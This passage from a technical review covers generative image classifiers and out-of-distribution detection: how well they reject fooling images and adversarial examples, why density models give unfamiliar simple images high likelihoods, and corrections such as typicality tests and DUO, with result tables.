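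Schott and colleagues also changed the softmax so that it can assign low confidence to meaningless images. They added a small constant to each class's exponentiated score before dividing by the total. When every score is tiny compared with the constant, the probabilities approach 10% for each digit. They chose the constant so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 90%.

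## How well do generative classifiers reject fooling images in tests?

Ghosh and colleagues tested the Gaussian mixture autoencoder on MNIST, on the SVHN house numbers and on COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects. They report exactly how many ordinary images the model rejects, but say only that it rejected most fooling images. Tests of other generative classifiers on optimised noise also rely on example pictures and give no rejection rates.

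### The cost on ordinary images

The table shows how the autoencoder handled ordinary test images. For the "few labels" rows, Ghosh and colleagues used labels for only 100 training images per class.

| Data | Accuracy without rejection | Labelled correctly | Labelled wrongly | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.67% | 97.97% | 0.22% | 1.81% |
| MNIST, few labels | 99.1% | 98.17% | 0.52% | 1.31% |
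| SVHN | 95.06% | 92.80% | 4.58% | 2.62% |
| SVHN, few labels | 86.42% | 83.54% | 13.64% | 2.82% |
| COIL-100 | 99.89% | 98.40% | 0% | 1.60% |

These rejection rates are higher than the thresholds were meant to produce. Under the 3σ rule, each of the two tests should reject 0.27% of ordinary images, so together they should reject at most 0.54%. On MNIST they reject more than three times that share. The codes or reconstruction errors of new digits must therefore vary more than the rule assumes. Looser thresholds would accept more of these digits, but also more fooling images.

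The model would have labelled most of the rejected digits correctly. Without rejection, it mislabels 33 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. The two tests reject 181 digits, only 11 of which are among those mistakes. On SVHN, rejection only lowers the error rate among labelled images from 4.94% to 4.70%. This is unsurprising because the tests are meant to reject unfamiliar images, and a 4 that looks like a 9 can still be familiar.

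Searching for a better code doesn't help much with these digits either. It gives the right label to 110 of the 181, which raises overall accuracy to 99.07%. But the encoder had already labelled 170 correctly, so accepting its answers would have been more accurate. The search is more useful for adversarial examples, where the encoder's answer is usually wrong.

### Searching for images that pass both tests

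For the fooling test, Ghosh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the encoder, the decoder and both thresholds. They started from images of uniform noise and used gradient descent to minimise

$$\left(\frac{\lVert x-g(f(x))\rVert^2}{\tau_{\text{dec}}}\right)^a+\left(\frac{d_t(x)}{\tau_{\text{enc}}}\right)^b$$

The first term compares the reconstruction error with its threshold, $\tau_{\text{dec}}$. The second compares $d_t(x)$, the distance between the image's code and the mean of the target class $t$, with the latent threshold, $\tau_{\text{enc}}$. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are greater than 1, so the penalty grows steeply once an image exceeds either threshold. The formula does not take into account whether the image looks like a digit.

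One test used 100 noise images, with every MNIST and SVHN class as a target. Most of the final images fooled the encoder but had very high reconstruction errors, so the model rejected them. The few images that passed had, according to the paper, become legitimate images of their target class, as expected from the model's design.

Ghosh and colleagues report limited evidence. They do not say how many images passed or how they decided that those images were legitimate. They show only some of the MNIST results, for targets 1 to 6.

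The search also seems to have failed to find good solutions, which certainly exist, because any real 6 that the model accepts keeps both fractions in the formula at or below 1. A search that ends with a very high reconstruction error has stopped far from all of them. If it usually can't find even a 6, its failure to find a meaningless image that passes is weak evidence that none exist. It may get stuck because images halfway between static and a 6 have codes outside the "6" cluster, where the penalty is steep. A different step size or different exponents might have avoided this, but the paper does not give the values used.

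Uniform noise may also be a poor starting point for generating fooling images, as it was for SPOOF. A black image would be a harder test of the reconstruction threshold, but Ghosh and colleagues did not try black images or evolved patterns.

They also did not test the method on natural unfamiliar inputs, such as letters or clothing, or on anything at the scale of ImageNet. They warn that variational autoencoders may not generate photographs as varied as ImageNet's well enough for the method to work, and suggest using invertible models instead.

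### Adversarial examples and the fixed noise

Ghosh and colleagues tested adversarial examples more thoroughly. One of their attacks, the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, each in the direction that most misleads the classifier. On MNIST, the autoencoder mislabelled at most 3.89% of these images, and larger changes led to more rejections and fewer wrong labels. The model also rejected every example from two stronger attacks on all three datasets.

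Those attacks misled the encoder but didn't account for the decoder. In another test, the attack targeted the encoder and both thresholds together. It started from 100 images of each class in MNIST and SVHN and aimed for each of the nine other classes, for 9,000 attempts per dataset. The model rejected or correctly labeled every resulting image. This search resembles the one for fooling images and could have the same weakness.

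Searching for better codes for the MNIST adversarial examples recovered the right label 97% of the time at $\epsilon = 0.06$ and 87% at $\epsilon = 0.30$.

They also tested giving every code the same amount of noise. When the encoder could instead choose the spread, and therefore the entropy, of each image's codes, the model rejected few adversarial examples and its error rate rose with $\epsilon$. They attribute this to blurry reconstructions, which force a higher rejection threshold. The fixed spread also produced more realistic faces when they trained both versions on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The experiment did not include fooling images.

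### A separate model for each digit

Schott and colleagues call their method, with its separate autoencoder for each digit, analysis by synthesis. It labels 99.0% of MNIST test digits correctly.

Schott and colleagues tested analysis by synthesis, a generative classifier, on "distal adversarials", their term for images that look like noise but get a confident label. They started from random noise and used gradient ascent to raise a classifier's confidence that the image was a 1 to at least 90%. This produced unrecognisable images for both an ordinary convolutional network and one trained to resist adversarial examples. They report that analysis by synthesis does not give high confidence to images far from the training data, but they give no success rate for the attack.

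The 90% target is hard to reach with analysis by synthesis, because its modified softmax gives even real test digits a median confidence of only 90%. A system that refused everything below 90% would therefore refuse half of the real digits. A practical threshold would have to be lower, and the test does not show how many noise images would reach, say, 60%.

The attack may also have been weak. Analysis by synthesis finds its codes through a search, so an attacker can't calculate gradients in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give the model an unfair advantage, although their tests on adversarial examples also included many attacks that don't need gradients.

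One result does suggest that the generative models matter. When Schott and colleagues added the modified softmax to ordinary convolutional networks, it brought no improvement on unrecognisable images. The modification lowers confidence only when every score is very low, and an ordinary network may give static a higher score for at least one class.

Accuracy on adversarial examples depends on what kind of change the attacker can make. Analysis by synthesis labelled 80% of digits correctly under the strongest combination of attacks when the total length of the change was limited to 1.5, compared with 8% for the ordinary network and 35% for the adversarially trained one. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, analysis by synthesis labelled only 8% correctly, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network. Converting every pixel to black or white before classification raised the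 accuracy of analysis by synthesis to 77%. This works because nearly all MNIST pixels are already black or white, unlike those in photographs.

The method is also slow. Its search begins with 80,000 random codes for every digit it classifies, and a similar classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 8 million. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 labelled only 54% of photographs correctly.

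Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) had already tried a simpler version of the idea in *Safer Classification by Synthesis*. They also trained one generative model per digit, but they measured only the distance between the input and the closest image each model could generate, without estimating density. The input gets the label of the model with the smallest distance, and a large distance is a reason to reject the input.

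The tests covered classifiers based on variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random codes into images, and a second network trained to distinguish those images from real ones. The GAN version labelled 97.81% of MNIST digits correctly and the autoencoder version 98.35%. Copying the label of the nearest training image was correct for 96.91%.

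To test rejection, Wang and colleagues mixed MNIST digits with 31,460 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, after removing characters that looked like digits. The characters made up 76% of the test set, and labelling one as any digit counted as an error. The researchers then raised each classifier's confidence threshold and measured the error rate among the images it still labelled.

An ordinary convolutional network could not get this error rate below 6.1%. It gave 5,644 images a confidence of 1, to within the computer's precision, and 343 of these were letters or other characters, so no threshold could separate them from the digits that received the same confidence. The 6.1% depends partly on the mix of digits and characters in the test. At this threshold, the network accepted only about 1.1% of the characters, but it also rejected nearly half of the real digits. With equal numbers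 of digits and characters, the error rate would have been about 2%.

The generative classifiers' error rate fell to zero as the threshold became stricter. In one example, the ordinary network labelled a character with maximum confidence, but the character was about ten times as far from its closest generated image as digits typically were. Using the generative models to refuse images and the ordinary network to label the rest gave an error rate no higher than the ordinary network's at any threshold.

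These characters are natural unfamiliar inputs, which nobody had optimised to match a generated image. A search might find unfamiliar inputs that do match, because the models are quite flexible. Wang and colleagues found that the generator for 8 could sometimes produce something close to a 5, so it might also produce shapes that aren't digits at all.

### Density from a classifier's own scores

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, do not use a separate generative model. In their joint energy-based model, JEM, the total that softmax divides by also represents the density:

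$$p(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_y \exp(o_y(x))$$

Here $o_y(x)$ is the score for class $y$, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the density integrate to one. $Z$ is too hard to calculate, but it is the same for every image, so we can compare images without it.

In an ordinary classifier, this sum may not reflect how common an image is, because training uses only the differences between scores. JEM adds a second objective that trains the sum directly. Each training step starts with an image from an earlier search or, 5% of the time, fresh uniform noise, and makes 20 small, partly random changes that tend to increase the sum. It then adjusts the network to lower the sum for the resulting image and raise it for a real photograph. JEM labelled 92.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network.

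Grathwohl and colleagues repeated the noise test, this time optimising images until the model was more than 90% confident that they showed a car. The resulting images were unstructured noise for a standard classifier and unrealistic images with some structure for an adversarially trained one. For JEM, they had recognisable parts of cars. The evidence is again a set of example images, this time for a single class.

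JEM's resistance probably comes partly from its training, which repeatedly starts from noise, searches for images to which the model assigns too high a density, and lowers that density. Hein and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a classifier on optimised noise, and the noise test uses a similar search. Attacks that start elsewhere, such as SPOOF, which starts from a black image, would show whether the resistance is more general.

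JEM's density was usually worse than a standard classifier's confidence at distinguishing natural unfamiliar inputs from CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the AUROC for each set of unfamiliar inputs.

| Unfamiliar images | Standard classifier's confidence | JEM's density | JEM's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
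| Faces (CelebA) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

*Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (2021) reports that density-based detection works better with its model than with the others it compares, and credits this to its more explicit joint modelling of images and labels. JEM is also difficult to train. Grathwohl and colleagues say that training regularly diverged and that they had to restart it with different settings.

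### Invertible classifiers on ImageNet

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, built a generative classifier for ImageNet from an invertible network, the kind of model that Ghosh and colleagues had suggested. It converts a photograph into a code of 150,528 numbers, as many as the photograph itself contains. The prior is again a mixture of Gaussians with one cluster per class, and the density of an image $x$ within class $y$ is

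$$p(x\mid y)=\mathcal N(f(x);\,\mu_y,\,I)\,\lvert\det J(x)\rvert$$

The last factor measures how much the network stretches or squeezes space around $x$. It is the same for every class, so if the classes are equally common, $x$ gets the label of the nearest cluster.

This model can't use reconstruction error to reject images, because inverting the network recovers every image perfectly, including static. It has to rely on density instead, so Mackowiak and colleagues reject images whose density is unusually low or unusually high compared with that of the training photographs.

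Training for density alone would produce a poor classifier. A purely generative version of the model needs 2.59 bits per dimension, or about 390,000 bits, to describe a photograph. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes at most 10 bits, so a model can describe photographs well while almost ignoring their labels. To deal with this, Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues had proposed a two-part loss in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020). One part rewards high density, and the other, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, rewards codes that are closer to the right cluster than to the wrong ones.

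The table shows Mackowiak and colleagues' results for increasing values of $\beta$. The last four columns give the AUROC for detecting photographs damaged in different ways.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Snow | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 | 0.953 | 0.929 | 0.330 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 | 0.948 | 0.878 | 0.309 | 0.512 |
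| 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 | 0.893 | 0.569 | 0.376 | 0.491 |
| 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 | 0.816 | 0.398 | 0.439 | 0.411 |
| Classification only | 76.27% | 47.01 | 0.395 | 0.428 | 0.409 | 0.470 |

A standard ResNet-50 labelled 77.40% of photographs correctly. Mackowiak and colleagues consider $\beta = 2$ the most robust setting, though it lowers accuracy by 5.67 percentage points. With this setting, the classifier detects noise well but rates photographs with added snow as more normal than undamaged ones.

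These are damaged photographs in which the object is usually still visible. The experiments did not include random static or fooling images. Static should be easy to reject at the two lowest values of $\beta$, by the same counting argument as for PixelDefend. The argument fails at the higher values because the versions with $\beta$ of 8 or more need more than 8 bits per dimension for real photographs, while a model that gave every possible image the same probability would need only 8.

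Mackowiak and colleagues also attacked the detector, using 200 photographs that they altered until the model gave a chosen wrong label. Fooling the $\beta = 1$ classifier took changes about twice as large as fooling ResNet-50 did. They then extended the attack so that it also tried to bring the image's density close to the median for training photographs. The table gives the detector's AUROC for different weights on this density goal.

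| $\beta$ | Goal ignored | Moderate weight | Heavy weight | Heavy weight, maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.855 | 0.753 | 0.9998 |
| 2 | 0.773 | 0.617 | 0.368 | 0.974 |

The attack produced the wrong label every time at these two settings. At $\beta = 2$ and a heavy weight, the detector did worse than random guessing. The altered images had lower contrast, which raises their density and seems to compensate for the added noise.

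In the last column, the attack also pushed the model's confidence in the wrong label as high as possible. This made detection easy, because the highest confidence occurs far outside the clusters, where the density is low. Fooling images optimised only for confidence should be easy to detect for the same reason, but an attacker can avoid this by stopping once the confidence is high enough.

### Diffusion classifiers

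A diffusion model can also serve as a classifier, and it works much better on varied photographs than analysis by synthesis does. However, no diffusion classifier from 2024 to 2026 appears to have a published rejection rate for noise or optimised fooling images. Researchers have mostly tested these classifiers on adversarial examples.

In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) gave a diffusion model the class label as an extra input. To classify a photograph, they calculated the photograph's density under each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels and chose the label that gave the highest density. This method classified 95.04% of test photographs correctly, almost matching the 95.42% of a standard network.

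Another test used images made by blending two photographs pixel by pixel. Some earlier generative classifiers gave the blends a higher density than either original. The diffusion model generally gave them a lower density, on average over 500 pairs. This is encouraging because the blends look like nonsense, but nobody had optimised them to get a high density or a confident label.

Zimmermann and colleagues made adversarial changes to 216 photographs, keeping each change within standard size limits, and the same classifier mislabelled every one. The high density of blended images therefore cannot explain why generative classifiers are vulnerable to such changes, because this model did not have that problem.

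They offer two possible reasons why results on MNIST do not carry over to photographs. Pixel distance reflects how similar two digits look reasonably well, but it does so poorly for photographs. A robust generative classifier may also need a latent space with few dimensions, and theirs had as many dimensions as the image. Both problems would also limit the Gaussian mixture autoencoder, since it depends on pixel distance and, for MNIST, on a code of only ten numbers.

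Later diffusion classifiers have done better. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reports state-of-the-art robustness to strong adaptive attacks. Before classifying an image, the method modifies it to raise its density under the diffusion model. This may help remove an adversarial change, but it could also make a fooling image more plausible.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) shows how such a classifier calculates its probabilities. For each class, the model adds noise to the image, tries to remove it with that class's label as a guide, and uses the errors to estimate a lower bound $\ell_y(x)$ on $\log p(x \mid y)$. The class probabilities are then approximately

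$$p(y\mid x)\approx\frac{\exp(\ell_y(x))}{\sum_j\exp(\ell_j(x))}$$

This is softmax again, so the density cancels out. The classifier has to choose a label for static, as LeNet does, even though it contains a model of the data. To reject images, it would need a separate threshold on the density or on the errors themselves.

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) describes a system in which a diffusion model checks the labels assigned by a separate classifier. In one experiment, the system was trained on CIFAR-10, with trucks as the unfamiliar class. The classifier was occasionally overconfident about a truck, but the diffusion model still gave the image and its wrong label a much lower likelihood than it gave to correctly labelled images. The trucks were natural images, so the experiment does not show how the system would handle an image designed to fool both models.

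Thresholding reconstruction errors is less reliable. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) note in *DUO* that a diffusion model may reconstruct out-of-distribution inputs as well as ordinary ones, or even better. Their detector therefore combines reconstruction error with a measure of how sensitive the model's internal features are. This raised average AUROC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest alternatives.

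## Why do generative models sometimes accept inputs unlike their training data?

A density threshold is useful only if unfamiliar images get lower densities than ordinary ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that unfamiliar images often get higher densities. They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on one set of images and measured the density it gave to other sets. The table shows the averages in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

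| Images | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images of the same kind | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Another data set | 2.389 (house numbers) | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |
| One plain colour | 0.589 (grey) | 0.339 (black) |

A Glow model trained on photographs encodes house numbers in 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than test photographs. Over 3,072 dimensions this adds up to about 3,300 bits, so Glow gives a house number a density roughly $10^{994}$ times that of a photograph. The whole distribution of densities is shifted, so a few extreme images do not explain the gap. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder had the same problem. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gives photographs lower densities than house numbers.

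The problem persists in newer models. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests a continuous normalising flow, which turns noise into an image by moving it gradually along a learned path. Trained on CIFAR-10, the flow detected house numbers from its density with an AUROC of 0.105, far worse than guessing. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports 0.026 with a different flow. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports it in a speech model.

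### Density and volume

One explanation is that an input can have high density and still be unlikely to occur. The probability of drawing an input from some region is the density multiplied by the region's volume, and in thousands of dimensions the volume can matter more than the density.

Take a Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its log density is

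$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The log density of a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, where $\lVert x \rVert^2 = 0$. For a random draw, $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1, so it is close to 3,072. The log density is therefore about 1,536 nats higher at the centre than at a typical point, while the log densities of random draws have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. Nearly all draws lie in a thin shell about 55 units from the centre, and the chance of a draw landing within half that distance is below $10^{-424}$.

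Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that deep generative models behave similarly. They define ordinary inputs by the typical set, which contains inputs whose log density is close to the model's average:

$$\lvert -\log p(x) - H \rvert \le \epsilon$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples from the model. In their earlier tests, the Fashion-MNIST model assigned an all-black image a higher density than any other input, yet never generated one. Samples from the CIFAR-10 model also never looked like house numbers.

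The Gaussian example involves no fitting error, so even a perfect density model could give its highest density to an input that never occurs. But distance from the shell is not a reliable test in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues measured this distance in the latent space of a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST, and the test flagged none of the batches of MNIST digits, even with 25 digits in a batch.

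### How little the model has to get wrong

Kim and Yoon use a formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem to show when the paradox arises. Let $P$ be the distribution of ordinary images, $Q$ the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and $p_\theta$ the model. The average log density of ordinary images minus that of unfamiliar ones is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

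Training reduces $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$, so this term is small for a good model. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$ measures how badly the model fits the unfamiliar images, and it must be large for detection to work. But if the unfamiliar images are much less varied than the ordinary ones, $H(Q) - H(P)$ is negative and can outweigh $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, in which case the model assigns the unfamiliar images a higher log-likelihood on average.

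The figures for Glow let us estimate how badly the model has to fit house numbers for detection to work. A Glow trained on house numbers encodes new ones in 2.057 bits per dimension, or about 6,319 bits per image. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 uses about 10,641 bits for a test photograph. A combined model could draw from the house-number model with a tiny probability $w$ and from the photograph model otherwise. It would use at most $6{,}319 + \log_2(1/w)$ bits for the average house number.

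If $w = 2^{-1020}$, the total is 7,339 bits, which matches the observed 2.389 bits per dimension. This combined model would generate a house number about once in $10^{307}$ samples, and its fit to the training photographs would barely change. House numbers would still have higher densities than photographs for any $w$ above about $2^{-4322}$.

The calculation shows how a model could give house numbers high densities and never generate one, although Glow does not literally contain a house-number model. It also suggests that the high densities need not be a mistake. If one in a billion of the photographs that CIFAR-10 represents showed a house number, the correct density for house numbers would be even higher than Glow's. A density threshold accepts images that need few bits, and an image can need few bits even if images of its kind are extremely rare.

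This also explains the asymmetry. No model can encode images in fewer bits, on average, than their entropy, and CIFAR-10 photographs are probably too varied to encode in 2.057 bits per dimension. When Bomatter and colleagues trained their flow on house numbers, its density detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.980.

### A preference for simple images

Models also assign higher density to simple images within a single data set. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by their density under several models. Photographs with smooth backgrounds and large even areas ranked highest, and cluttered or textured ones ranked lowest.

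Each model's ranking of the photographs correlated with a ranking by JPEG file size, a rough measure of complexity. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ (an improved PixelCNN), 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence. DINOv2, a network that learns image features without labels, showed a clear preference on larger ImageNet photographs but not on CIFAR-10, possibly because enlarging the small CIFAR-10 images disrupted its ranking.

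Generative models can assign higher densities to simple images even when trained only on complex ones. Lu and colleagues retrained Glow on only the 10% of photographs with the lowest densities, which were the most complex. Its ranking of test photographs by density had a correlation of 1.00 with the original model's ranking. When they trained models on a single complex photograph, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.89 for Glow and 0.94 to 0.96 for iGPT, but only 0.13 for PixelCNN++. Glow's higher densities for simple images seem to come partly from its design, because an untrained Glow's ranking had a correlation of 0.48 with the trained model's. For untrained versions of iGPT and PixelCNN++, there was almost no correlation.

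Other experiments vary simplicity more directly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrà and colleagues, from *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), that starts with random noise and repeatedly averages neighbouring pixels. The likelihood tends to rise as the image becomes simpler. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same pattern in recordings of brain activity, where completely flat segments had the highest likelihoods.

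Nalisnick and colleagues had offered a narrower explanation based on variance. If two data sets have about the same average image $x_0$, the difference in their average log densities is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\big)$$

where $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$ are the covariances of the two data sets. Near a peak the curvature is negative, so the data set with less variance gets the higher density. House numbers have about the same mean as CIFAR-10 photographs and less variance in every colour channel. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which reduces the variance, also raised the density of both kinds of image.

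Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The noise raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which implies that it had a standard deviation of about 1.6 brightness levels out of 256. The variance was still well below the photographs' 0.06262, so by the variance formula the house numbers should still have had higher densities. Instead, their densities fell below those of the photographs. Kim and Yoon got a similar result with slightly stronger noise, which brought the AUROC close to 1.

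This is good evidence that fine smoothness matters more than overall variance in an ordinary Glow. It is weaker evidence against the original analysis, which derived its prediction for a restricted Glow that stretches space by the same amount everywhere. In an ordinary Glow, the amount of stretching varies between images and almost completely determines the density ranking (correlation of 0.9975).

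Lu and colleagues do not settle why so many kinds of network assign higher likelihoods to simple images. It is probably partly because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours. A model that learns this pattern can predict the pixels of a smooth image very accurately, whatever the image shows.

### Whether averaging several models helps

The high densities could also arise by chance during training. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many different density models can fit the same training data equally well, so the likelihoods from any one of them are unreliable for inputs unlike that data. If so, separately trained models should assign different likelihoods to the same unfamiliar image.

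Separately trained flow models mostly assign similar likelihoods to images of house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting weights and got nearly the same result as with one. Bomatter and colleagues used WAIC, which takes the average log-likelihood over five flows and subtracts its variance, so that greater variation between the flows makes an image more suspect. This raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.332, which was still worse than guessing because the flows' likelihoods varied about as much on ordinary images as on unfamiliar ones.

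The fitted models may therefore be wrong in the same systematic way. Different training could correct some of these errors. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models give unfamiliar images lower likelihoods, though these models' densities can still be inaccurate away from the training data. JEM, from the previous section, did better than guessing on house numbers, perhaps because its training lowers the density of images found by a search.

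### Reconstruction error favours easy images

Reconstruction error has a related fault, which Javid and colleagues analysed for diffusion models. Suppose such a model removes added noise as well as possible for ordinary images. Its average error on unfamiliar images minus its average error on ordinary ones is then

$$\Delta = (e_Q - e_P) + m, \qquad m \ge 0$$

Here $e_Q$ is the lowest average error that any denoiser could achieve on the unfamiliar images, and $e_P$ is the same for the ordinary ones. The mismatch $m$ is the extra error from denoising the unfamiliar images with a denoiser designed for the ordinary ones. A detector relies on $m$, but if the unfamiliar images are easier to denoise than the ordinary ones, $e_Q - e_P$ is negative and can outweigh $m$.

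A denoiser can have lower error on unfamiliar inputs than on ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the added noise also has variance 1. The best denoiser for these inputs halves the noisy value. Its average squared error is 0.5 on ordinary inputs, but only 0.2525 on unfamiliar inputs that cluster around 0 with variance 0.01. A denoiser made for the unfamiliar inputs would have an error of about 0.01, which is 0.49 lower than the error on ordinary inputs. Using the wrong denoiser adds back only 0.24, about half of that difference. An input of exactly 0 has an even lower error, 0.25.

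Javid and colleagues measured both quantities for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a separate denoiser trained on house numbers for comparison. The mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of the house numbers' advantage, depending on the model and the amount of noise, so both models restored house numbers more accurately than the kind of photographs they were trained on.

Their detector, DUO, adds a second measurement, which they explain with ordinary images that lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar ones that lie midway between. With enough noise, an image could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser predicts a point near the middle, which happens to be right for the unfamiliar images. But near the middle the denoiser is also unusually sensitive, because a slight change to the noisy image can shift its prediction towards one sheet or the other. Spigler's test for valleys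 relied on a similar idea.

DUO measures sensitivity inside the network, because later layers can hide it:

1. Add noise to the image, and shift the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions.
2. Record how an intermediate layer responds to each shift.
3. Add up the strength of the three dominant patterns of response.
4. Combine this sensitivity with the reconstruction error, after scaling both on ordinary images.

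DUO needs no unfamiliar images for calibration, because Javid and colleagues chose the layer using rotated and flipped copies of ordinary images as stand-ins. Its average AUROC over 12 pairs of data sets was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for EigenScore, the next best method. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image, while EigenScore takes 9.48. Some pairs remain difficult for DUO. For example, with a model trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC for detecting faces was 0.544, barely better than guessing.

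### Corrections to the likelihood

The table gives AUROCs for eight scores. Each column lists the model's training data set first, and "photographs" means CIFAR-10.

| Score | Photographs vs house numbers | Photographs vs faces | Faces vs house numbers | Faces vs photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.179 | 0.728 |
| WAIC | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.609 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
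| Complexity correction | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.077 | 0.224 |
| Density of states | 0.802 | 0.432 | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Signal in the Noise | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 | 0.910 |
| Entropy adjustment | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Bomatter and colleagues produced the first six rows with the same type of flow. The last two rows come from Kim and Yoon and from Javid and colleagues, who used other models, so small differences between them and the rest mean little. Image preparation can matter as much as the method. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC for distinguishing photographs from faces fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the faces instead of enlarging the photographs. Enlarging the photographs makes them blurry, which is easy to detect.

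The typicality test rejects images whose density is unusually high or low, as Mackowiak and colleagues did with their ImageNet classifier. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy $H$ by averaging the negative log density over the training images. They set the threshold $\epsilon$ by repeatedly sampling held-out ordinary images, so that the test wrongly rejects about 1% of them. The test can also be applied to a batch of images, using their average negative log density. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten.

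Testing images in batches is little help against a single fooling image, and the test fails when two data sets have similar densities. With a PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, it flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters from NotMNIST, fewer than the 5% of ordinary batches it flagged by mistake. With a variational autoencoder trained on the same clothing images, it flagged 99% of batches of just two letters. The test also treats simple photographs as suspect. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiment, the images it scored as most abnormal were genuine CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

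A complexity correction takes the number of bits the generative model needs to encode an image and subtracts the number a general-purpose compressor such as PNG needs, so that an image isn't accepted just because it is simple. This raises the AUROC for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.782, but with a flow trained on faces it does worse than the plain likelihood. For faces against house numbers, Kim and Yoon got 0.800 with one flow and Bomatter and colleagues got 0.077 with another, so the correction seems to depend heavily on the model and the details of the calculation.

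Lu and colleagues report that Glow still ranks simple images higher after a JPEG-based correction, with a correlation of 0.96 between the corrected ranking and JPEG simplicity. This is surprising because the correction was designed to cancel the effect of simplicity, and it is hard to reconcile with the large improvement on house numbers. The two tests may have applied or scaled the correction differently.

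Density of states estimation uses the log density and its two parts, one from the flow's latent space and one from how the flow stretches space. It fits a curve to the distribution of each of these three quantities over the training images and flags unusual combinations. It does slightly better than typicality in every column but, like typicality, does worse than guessing at telling photographs from faces.

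Kim and Yoon's entropy adjustment tries to remove the advantage of simple images by adding noise to them. It uses ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to compare features of the new image with stored features of the training images. The less similar the image is to its closest match, the more noise the method adds before measuring the density. The AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.026 to 0.992.

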